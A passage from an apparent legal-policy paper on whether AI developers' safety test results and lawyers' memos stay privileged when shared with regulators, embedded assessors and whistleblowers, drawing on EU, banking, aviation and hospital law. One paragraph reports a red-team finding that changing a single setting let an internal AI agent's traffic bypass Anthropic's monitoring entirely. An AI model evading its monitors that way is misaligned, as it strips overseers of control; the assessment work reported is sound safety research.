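The company must normally submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. The public may see a summary at most. The Code does not allow redactions for privilege, but the company does not have to include its lawyers' advice on liability.

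Officials can use the samples to check some of the company's conclusions, which they cannot do with a summary like those California and New York require. But a small sample can miss rare failures. If a test produced 12 dangerous answers in 200 runs and the company sent five answers chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the five was dangerous would be only about 27%. The AI Office would need to ask for many more answers, or for the full logs.

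The chapter also makes it harder to claim that a safety assessment was purely legal work. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, summarizes a commitment to base development and release decisions on whether the systemic risks are acceptable.

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act but have to show by other means that they comply.

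### The AI Office's powers in December 2026

The duties on providers began in August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

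Article 91 of the Act allows the Office to request the required documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A provider risks a fine if it doesn't respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A broad enough request can therefore cover a test that the company left out of its model report.

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Under the Commission's procedural rules, in force since 10 August, the Commission may demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the source code, along with every level of access that employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. In an urgent case, it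 can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The Office's evaluators, like the government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act, could test a model for biological dangers themselves, but they would need the company's records to learn what the company knew before release.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for a continuing violation the period starts only when the violation ends. The five years would therefore not run during continued concealment, whereas DuPont might have argued that the time limit had expired for the early years of its silence.

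In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission must protect business secrets and other confidential information in the documents companies submit, and its outside experts must keep what they see confidential. A company that fails to identify its confidential material when asked can lose this protection. The Commission can disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest, but the company has at least a week to object. These rules do not require the Commission to treat the information as privileged.

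### A report that a US developer calls privileged

Suppose the developer in the biological-weapons example sells its model in Europe. Its in-house lawyers commissioned the better test, which produced 40 dangerous answers in 200 runs, and their report contains the results and an assessment of the company's liability. The AI Office asks for every biological test of the model, and the company hands over the whole report. Later, victims of an attack sue in an American federal court and ask for the report too.

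If EU courts applied the competition rules to AI, the company's right to withhold the report from the AI Office would depend on who had commissioned it:

| Who commissioned the report | Could the company withhold it from the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| In-house lawyers | No |
| An outside law firm qualified only in the US | Uncertain, because no EU court has decided the point |
| An outside law firm qualified in Europe | Only what it wrote to get or give legal advice, which probably excludes test results used for the release decision |

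The American judge would first decide whether the report was ever privileged in the United States. The test results probably were not, because the company needed them to decide whether to release the AI system. The lawyers' assessment of liability probably was privileged. The EU rule would not change that, because the judge would ordinarily apply American law to advice given in the United States.

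The company could still have waived its privilege over the assessment by giving it to the AI Office. Voluntary disclosure to a regulator usually waives attorney–client privilege against everyone, unless a law permits selective waiver. But Paul Weiss' *A Judicial Reminder That U.S. In-house Legal Advice Is Disclosable* (2026) notes that answering a formal decision backed by penalties, rather than a mere request, is commonly accepted as avoiding waiver. The General Court found that Broadcom had not shown it would lose its American privilege by obeying the Commission, but an EU court's view of American law does not bind an American judge.

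An Article 91 request resembles the formal decision in *Broadcom*, because the company can be fined for refusing. The company's argument would be stronger if it had objected in writing and disclosed only what the Office required. If it had included the lawyers' assessment in its model report without being asked, the victims could argue that it acted voluntarily, since signing the Code is optional and the Code did not require it to include that advice. The company could cite its duties under the Act, but those concern the model's risks, not the company's liability.

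If the assessment was also work product, the victims could argue that the company had waived that protection too, because a regulator that can fine the company is an adversary. The company would reply that it was complying with routine supervision, which would be more convincing if it had disclosed the assessment before the Office opened proceedings against it.

The victims would have little chance of getting the report from the Commission because of its confidentiality duties. But those duties do not bind the company, so an American court could order it to produce its own copy of anything not privileged. The victims would probably receive the 200 prompts and answers, possibly under a protective order, while the company withheld the lawyers' view of its liability.

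## Laws that let regulators see protected safety findings

A developer that voluntarily gives a privileged report to an American regulator risks waiving the privilege, just as it would by giving the report to the EU's AI Office. People the developer has injured may then be able to obtain the report, so its lawyers have a good reason to keep it from officials who could act on it. Congress has removed this reason for banks, and has used other methods to protect safety reports made by airlines and hospitals.

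### Selective waiver in the courts

The idea that a company can show a document to the government and keep it from everyone else comes from *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified, a metals company, had hired a law firm to investigate whether it kept a slush fund for bribing its customers' purchasing agents. It gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in response to a subpoena. Weatherhead, a brass manufacturer that was suing Diversified over the alleged bribes, also sought the report. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, held that Diversified had made only a "limited waiver" of privilege. It reasoned, in a single sentence, that a broader waiver might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them. The ruling came too late to keep the report from Weatherhead, which had already obtained it after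 disclosures by the SEC.

Nine other appeals courts had rejected selective waiver by April 2012, when the Ninth Circuit joined them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012). In the Ninth Circuit's case, which arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman, a lawyer who had worked for the film producer Marc Toberoff took documents from Toberoff's files and sent them to D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft. At his request, they issued a subpoena for the documents and promised not to give them to outsiders unless the law or a court required it. He handed over everything unredacted, and D.C. Comics argued that he had waived any privilege.

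Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain agreed with D.C. Comics in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012). He reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage frank talk between clients and lawyers, whereas selective waiver encourages disclosure to the government. He thought the Eighth Circuit's fear had "proven unjustified", since companies still hired outside lawyers and cooperated with investigators in places where courts rejected selective waiver. He also held that the prosecutors' promise could not preserve the privilege, even if it counted as a confidentiality agreement, because a contract made after the legal advice could not have made the client more candid when asking for it.

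Even a firm agreement with an agency may not keep privileged material confidential. The energy company Williams gave federal investigators material from its lawyers' internal investigation under a non-waiver agreement. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit held that the company's privilege claim did not override the government's duty to give the material to a former Williams employee it was prosecuting, as Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2009) reports.

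Involuntary disclosure does not automatically waive privilege, so a company can argue that it had no choice. But O'Scannlain held that a subpoena alone does not make disclosure involuntary if the recipient faces no threat of contempt. The First Circuit took an even stricter view of papers that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave to a Defense Department auditor. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* quotes the court's reasoning that MIT voluntarily became a defence contractor and accepted the duty to disclose. An AI developer that promised in a government contract to share its safety findings could lose privilege in the same way.

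### What Rule 502 solves

Federal Rule of Evidence 502, enacted in 2008, reduces the cost of disclosing a privileged document but does not allow selective waiver. The text of *Rule 502* of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses three situations that matter here:

- If a company deliberately gives a privileged document to a federal agency, it usually keeps the privilege over related material, as GM did with its interview notes.
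- If it discloses the document by mistake, it keeps the privilege as long as it took reasonable care and acted promptly to correct the error.
- A federal judge can order that disclosure connected with a case before the court does not waive privilege in any other case. A private agreement without such an order binds only the parties who sign it.

If an AI company voluntarily gives a federal regulator its lawyers' memo on a dangerous model when no lawsuit is pending, no judge can issue a protective order to preserve the privilege. The company would lose the privilege over that memo but would probably keep it over related ones.

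An earlier draft of the rule would have protected that memo too. In 2007 the advisory committee took the selective-waiver clause out of the draft and sent it to Congress separately, without taking a position on it, according to a post by Bexis (2007) on the Drug and Device Law blog. Congress adopted the rule without that clause. McGuireWoods quotes the sponsor's statement that the rule gives courts no basis for letting parties agree to selective waiver.

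The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, opposed the clause. Compliance Week's *Proposed Evidence Rule Leaves GCs Wary* explains that these lawyers feared the government would demand privileged material more often. The risk of waiver gives a company a respectable reason to refuse, which the clause would have removed. *The Death of Selective Waiver* (2009), a law journal article, also argued that dropping the clause was right.

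Supporters of selective waiver for AI findings would need to persuade Congress. According to a document from U.S. Courts, Congress must directly enact federal rules on privilege, unlike other rules of evidence. O'Scannlain also left the decision to legislators, because it requires weighing people's access to evidence against other public interests.

### Bank supervision

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress enacted in 2006, a person who gives privileged information to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor during supervision can still claim privilege against everyone else. A bank can therefore let examiners read a lawyer's memo about its lending practices, and a borrower who sues cannot argue that the bank waived privilege by sharing it. According to Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*, another provision lets designated federal agencies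 share such material with other federal agencies without waiving the privilege.

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), it did not add the agency to the list of protected recipients in section 1828(x). Mondaq's *CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* describes the CFPB's argument that it had the same authority as the older supervisors anyway. Banks had to rely on the CFPB's view of the law until Congress added the agency by name. A statute creating an AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty by including a non-waiver clause.

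Supervisors' power to compel a bank to hand over privileged material is disputed. Section 1828(x) sets out the effect of submitting information but does not expressly require anyone to submit it. The agencies believe it supports their view that their broad power to examine banks includes privileged records. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* tells in-house lawyers that examiners can question them fully and inspect all their records.

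*Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, a 2018 memorandum by seven law firms, challenged this position. The firms have the better reading of section 1828(x), which lets banks give regulators privileged documents without waiving privilege against third parties but does not require them to do so. The rules for enforcement proceedings at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also exempt privileged documents from discovery. No court appears to have settled whether banks can also withhold them in examinations. Banks have little reason to bring a test case, because examiners can lower their ratings or delay their mergers.

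People who sue banks lose little under the law, because it preserves only privileges that already existed. They can still demand business records and question employees. K&L Gates notes that banks also benefit from a bank examination privilege that other companies lack. It protects supervisors' opinions and recommendations, but not facts. In a class action described in WBK's *Litigation Developments*, a judge held that this privilege did not cover factual reports and ordered a bank to produce about 18,500 documents it had withheld.

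Bank supervisors also handle files that could cause harm if leaked. In July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agreed on a common procedure for "highly sensitive" information. Bank managers identify the material, which can include network diagrams and detailed penetration test results (Orrick, *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials*, 2026). Examiners can then read it at the bank instead of copying it to agency systems (OCC, *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information*, 2026), and they keep access throughout the examination. The agencies will normally tell affected banks of a material breach of supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it (Federal Reserve, 2026).

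There is no good measure of whether section 1828(x) made banks more candid or safer. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that a well-informed supervisor can still act too slowly. The Federal Reserve's own review found that examiners had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and depositors could not have acted on them because the law keeps such findings confidential.

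Supervisors may also grow too close to the banks they watch, and this risk is greater when nobody outside the agency can see what its staff overlooked. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that Congress's audit office has repeated its concern that the FDIC does not require case managers to rotate between banks. The FDIC and OCC proposed in mid-2026 to let banks share some confidential supervisory information without asking permission, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The change would help banks' advisers and business partners more than the public.

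### Voluntary reports in aviation

Bank supervisors rely mostly on what a bank's managers submit, but aviation regulators also collect reports from individual pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers about mistakes that nobody else may have noticed. Since 1976, NASA has run a national reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and publishes many of them in a searchable database. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA usually does not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

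Many airlines run their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reads each report and recommends a response. The FAA generally responds to an accepted report with advice or retraining instead of punishment. Federal law also limits when the FAA can disclose safety information that people provide voluntarily, even in response to freedom of information requests.

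These restrictions apply to the FAA, not to an airline that is being sued. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after trying to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people aboard. In the litigation that followed, Comair argued that its employees' safety reports were privileged. The federal court in Lexington rejected that argument in 2008 because Congress had limited what the FAA could disclose but had not created a privilege against discovery. The court also declined to create one itself. In 1997, however, a federal court in Florida had recognized a limited privilege for similar reports after an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia.

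The Lexington decision is more consistent with the usual rule that judges should be slow to create new privileges, especially where Congress has already considered the subject. Under the decision, crash victims can still obtain the airline's copies of the reports, its maintenance records and the testimony of its staff. Judges can protect the people who file reports, whose candour the programmes depend on, by ordering their names removed.

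Employees kept filing reports after the decision. NASA's system alone has received more than two million. This suggests protection from punishment matters more to pilots than protection from discovery in a lawsuit against their employer, although a count of reports cannot measure what was left out of them.

The industry and the FAA jointly estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Voluntary reports helped identify hazards, but airlines also introduced better ground-warning equipment and training in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

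The collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, showed that the system could collect warnings without anyone acting on them effectively. Crash investigators reviewed voluntary reports and FAA records from 2011 to 2024 and found that helicopters near the airport had set off at least one airliner's collision alarm every month.

### Patient safety work product

Congress gave hospitals stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which followed a 1999 estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Doctors were reluctant to write about their mistakes because patients' lawyers might obtain the records. The Act therefore lets hospitals send information to patient safety organizations, outside bodies that the federal health department certifies to study errors and recommend improvements.

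The protected material, called patient safety work product, includes reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for and sends to a patient safety organization, the organization's own analysis, and the hospital's deliberations about what to report. Litigants generally cannot obtain this material or use it as evidence, and it remains protected after the hospital sends it to the organization. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case after reading it privately, but only if it contains material evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

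The Act does not protect a patient's medical record, billing information or other original records. Nor does it protect information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its system for reporting to a safety organization. An injured patient can still get the chart and question the nurses, but usually cannot get the hospital's analysis of what went wrong.

Regulators may not get the analysis either. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to make the pharmacy chain Walgreens give reports of medication errors to the state agency that licenses pharmacists, because Walgreens had prepared them for a patient safety organization. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act makes companies more candid with a body that can advise but not punish them, so it is a poor model where a regulator needs the findings to decide whether a product is safe to sell.

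Courts have disagreed most about records that hospitals must keep regardless of the Act. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect an incident report required by state regulations, even if the hospital stored it in its patient safety system. Two years later, the court narrowed that ruling. Hospitals that had met their separate reporting duties could keep their analyses in the protected system, but if a hospital had not met them, a judge could search the system for the required information.

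Florida's dispute involved a broader state right, which voters had added to the constitution in 2004, giving patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court held that records required by Florida law were not patient safety work product, so the federal Act did not override the amendment. Federal health officials had similarly concluded in 2016 guidance that a hospital cannot protect a record it makes to satisfy an outside legal duty by also sending it to a safety organization.

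The evidence that the Act made patients safer is mixed. A 2019 review by the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. About 80% of those hospitals said its feedback had helped prevent future errors, but these were the hospitals' own opinions. In separate reviews of medical records, the inspector general found that 27% of Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) suffered some harm during hospital stays in October 2008, and 25% in October 2018. Even with privilege, hospitals had failed to record about half of the harm found in the second review, perhaps because staff often did not recognize it as reportable.

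### Privileges for self-criticism and environmental audits

Before Congress acted, some judges tried to protect candid internal reviews. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to give a malpractice plaintiff the minutes of meetings at which doctors had reviewed a patient's death. The court thought doctors would not criticize one another honestly if a patient's lawyer could use their words. Companies in other industries soon claimed the same protection, which became known as the self-critical analysis privilege.

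In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of the ship's safety committee meetings. The Ninth Circuit held that even if a privilege for self-critical analysis existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews held before an accident. The court reasoned that companies already have strong reasons to hold these reviews, above all to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow, so the risk of disclosure is unlikely to stop them. It distinguished them from reviews held after an accident, when people may be less willing to write candidly about who was at fault.

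*Dowling* is a serious obstacle to any claim that judges should recognize a special privilege for AI safety tests, because a developer that tests every new model before release is much closer to the cruise company in that case than to the doctors in *Bredice*. But the cruise company's incentives to hold safety meetings don't explain why it would keep detailed minutes. A company may keep holding safety reviews while writing down less of what people say, as companies did after the data-breach rulings.

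Some state legislatures created a similar privilege for companies' environmental audits. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and more than twenty states eventually adopted laws that kept voluntary audits confidential, reduced penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or did both. Supporters hoped that companies would look harder for violations if prosecutors and neighbours could not use the results against them.

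EPA opposed the privilege, arguing that secrecy would hide evidence of violations, prevent communities from learning about pollution and cause lawsuits over what counted as an audit. It also doubted that companies needed the incentive. In a 1995 survey that EPA cited, more than 90% of companies that conducted audits said they did so partly to correct violations before inspectors found them. EPA had leverage because states need its approval to run many federal environmental programmes. Texas narrowed its audit law in 1997 after negotiating with the agency.

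EPA instead offered companies lower penalties for disclosing violations. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. It may still have to pay back any profit it made by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm. It gives companies no right to keep the audit secret, so neighbours lose no evidence.

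### Designs for an AI regulator

Each of these systems would produce a different result in the biological-weapons example. The company's own test found 12 dangerous answers in 200 runs, and the test its lawyers commissioned found 40. The lawyers also wrote a memo on liability. The table assumes that Congress adapted each system to AI.

| Model | What officials would see | What victims could still obtain |
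|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Both tests, plus the memo if the company submitted it or the law clearly required it to | Anything that was not privileged to begin with, probably including most of the test results |
| Aviation reports | Employees' accounts of dangerous results, possibly without names | The company's copies of those accounts, and the test logs |
| Patient safety work product | Possibly neither the tests nor the memo, if the company sent its analysis to a private safety body | Original logs and legally required records, but not the analysis |
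| Environmental-audit policy | Whatever the company reported in return for a lower penalty | Everything that is not privileged, including what the company told the regulator |

Bank supervision law is the best starting point because it preserves privilege over documents shared with a regulator without making any new category of document secret. Test logs that were not privileged before a company sent them to the regulator would not become privileged afterwards. A hospital-style law would be much easier to abuse, because a developer could prepare its most damaging analysis for the protected body and leave victims with raw logs that few of them could interpret.

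An AI law would also need to state whether the regulator can demand privileged material, which section 1828(x) leaves open. The regulator needs all the test results, including those that lawyers commissioned, to decide whether a model is safe, but it rarely needs the lawyers' opinion on who might win a lawsuit. Congress could require companies to submit the test results and let them decide whether to submit the legal opinion. A state could not achieve as much alone, because federal courts might not honour its non-waiver clause.

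A non-waiver clause deprives victims of evidence if the company would have shown its lawyers' memo to the regulator anyway, to win approval or leniency. Without the clause, victims could have obtained the memo through waiver of privilege. If the company would otherwise have shown the memo to nobody, the clause gives the regulator new information and takes nothing from victims. O'Scannlain thought that companies usually cooperate without special protection.

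Whether the law should protect these disclosures probably depends on when a company makes them. After a disaster, a company already has strong reasons to cooperate with prosecutors, as GM did when it volunteered privileged documents. Before anyone is hurt, it gains less by showing a regulator a frank account of a model's dangers. A legislature could therefore protect disclosures made during routine supervision and apply the ordinary waiver rules once an investigation into actual harm begins. The regulator would get the lawyers' analysis while it could still prevent the harm, and victims would be at less of a disadvantage than if the law protected every disclosure.

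Lower penalties, as in EPA's policy, would avoid that drawback, but under current law they would not persuade many AI companies to disclose their findings. California's fines are so low that a discount is worth little to a developer that fears lawsuits from thousands of people. Injury claims over PFOA cost DuPont far more than its penalties did, and a company facing similar claims worries mainly that plaintiffs will read its findings.

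Confidential access also helps only if officials act on what they learn, which they failed to do in the cases of Silicon Valley Bank and the airport in Washington. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the number of test runs and failures and keeping the rest confidential. In the example, the public would learn of the 40 failures before the attack, and victims would know which logs to ask for afterwards.

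## Outside assessors and employees who report risks

A regulator that can demand every test result still has to know that a test exists. In the biological-weapons example, the company could publish the 12 dangerous answers from its own test and keep the 40 from the lawyers' test in a report it calls privileged. Outside assessors working inside the company might come across the second test, or an employee might tell a regulator about it. Neither needs a court order, but both usually work under confidentiality terms that the company helped to write.

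### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Anthropic instead lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

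Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A company's right to redact an outside review can matter more than its lack of a veto over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review entirely, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had read only one internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found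 most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so its stated reason was competition, not privilege. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

METR also read the private version of a risk report Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out how close the estimate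 was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A lawsuit might eventually have produced the private report, because it already existed. Assessors can also find things that nobody has written down, which a document request could not reveal. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. One finding, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), was that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

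### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- **Apollo Research**, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
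- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **METR** plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within agreed limits.
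- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

The restriction on Transluce could hide the most important results, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. But according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's copy would probably be an ordinary business record. If the model later caused harm, a plaintiff could ask for it to show what the directors knew.

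Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable, though it can report which requests for more access OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). This is a serious gap, because staff may raise concerns with one another on Slack that never reach a formal report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

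The new terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo Research can now explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions, and describes this right as essential to the pilot in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

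Delaying publication of an assessor's findings can be justified, because publishing a working attack before the company has repaired the weakness would help attackers. In September OpenAI asked that assessors allow time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But if the company releases the model in the meantime, customers will start using it without knowing about the finding.

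### Sharing privileged documents with an assessor

If a company shows an assessor its lawyers' memo on liability, it will probably lose attorney–client privilege over the memo. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this, because the assessor is still an outsider.

The company could argue that an assessor with employee-like access counts as an employee. Some courts treat certain outside consultants this way. In *United States v. Graf* (2010), the Ninth Circuit did so for a consultant who helped run a company and spoke for it. An assessor does neither of these things, and the argument gets weaker the more independent the assessor is.

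Work product is safer to share because an independent assessor is not an adversary. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical had not waived protection by showing work product to its independent auditor, which had to keep it confidential. An AI company could make the same argument about an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement. The argument would fail for anything the company had agreed to let the assessor publish.

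Privilege can cover an assessor's work if a law firm hires the assessor to help it give legal advice and everyone keeps the results confidential, as companies tried to arrange in the data-breach cases. This arrangement is poorly suited to METR or Apollo Research, whose purpose is to inform the public.

Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which would make privilege even harder to claim over that work.

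Privilege can also limit what assessors publish. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers be allowed to redact legally privileged material, commercial secrets and information that threatens security. The exception for privilege is reasonable for real legal advice, but an assessor has no judge to check whether a redacted passage is really privileged. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the company to list what it withheld as privileged and why, as it would in a lawsuit.

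Companies also have a legitimate reason to withhold such documents from assessors entirely, because disclosure could waive privilege. Congress lets banks show privileged material to their supervisors without waiving privilege, but no comparable law covers private AI assessors.

### When a court demands an assessor's records

People who sue an AI company can also subpoena the assessor. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted safety reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. This matters more for privileged documents, and for the notes and new test results that the assessor creates, than for ordinary business records, which a plaintiff could already request from the company.

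The paper proposes that the contract between the developer and the assessor require the assessor, if a court or agency demands these records, to notify the developer where the law allows and to seek a protective order or confidential treatment for sensitive information. The contract would also preserve any whistleblowing rights and protect the assessor from lawsuits over honest work within the agreed scope.

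OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts already contained a similar clause, which let the recipient make disclosures required by law or court order if it made diligent efforts to limit them, sought confidential treatment and let the other party take part in the proceedings. Such clauses give a company time to object, but they cannot make an unprivileged document privileged. If the company's objection fails, the plaintiff gets the document, perhaps with limits on who may read it.

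Rules on keeping notes could have a larger effect. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts restrict copies taken offsite and set terms for retaining, deleting or escrowing an assessor's notes. Deleting the notes reduces the risk of theft but would destroy an independent record of what the company knew. Placing them in escrow with a third party would keep them secure and preserve them for a court to examine.

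### Whom California's whistleblower rules protect

Employees may know about a test that no assessor is shown, a briefing that nobody wrote down, or a study that managers cancelled before it began. Two former Meta researchers, for example, told the Senate that lawyers had limited what they could study.

SB 53 only requires frontier developers to publish summaries of risk, but it forbids them from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. It also bars contracts and policies that would prevent such reports. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem.

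Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting risks. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must normally inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The main criticism is that the act protects too few people. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and employees in other jobs, such as a sales engineer who hears from a customer about a dangerous result. SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers. All California employees keep their older right to report suspected violations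 of law to the government, but a dangerous model may not be illegal.

In the biological-weapons example, a company employee who assesses biological risk could rely on SB 53 when telling the attorney general that the published report omitted the lawyers' test and its 40 dangerous answers. The act would not protect a contractor the law firm hired to run that test. Moving tests to outside counsel can therefore reduce the number of people the act protects, as well as strengthen the claim to privilege.

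### Documents marked privileged

Labeling a document privileged does not by itself make it unlawful to give it to a regulator. Test results in a lawyer's report might not be privileged, and an employee can describe the test to the regulator without handing over the report.

SB 53 does not mention privilege, so a court would have to decide whether the law protects someone who discloses a lawyer's memo on liability. Federal securities rules are a reason not to assume it does. The SEC forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it, but makes an exception for certain information connected with a lawyer's representation of a client. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover privilege or dangers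 that involve no violation.

An employee who leaks a privileged memo to a government agency usually does not waive the company's privilege. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that the power to waive it belongs to the company's management. The company can therefore ask for the memo back and try to stop the agency from using it. Agencies often have separate lawyers screen such documents so that investigators never read privileged passages. The tip can still help investigators if it tells them that a risk test was run, because they can then ask for the logs and question the testers.

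The amount an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a whistleblower who had copied nearly eleven gigabytes of company files in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy might protect someone who took only what they reasonably needed. A tester who copied a single report would have a much better defence than one who copied a team's whole folder.

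### Lawyers who report

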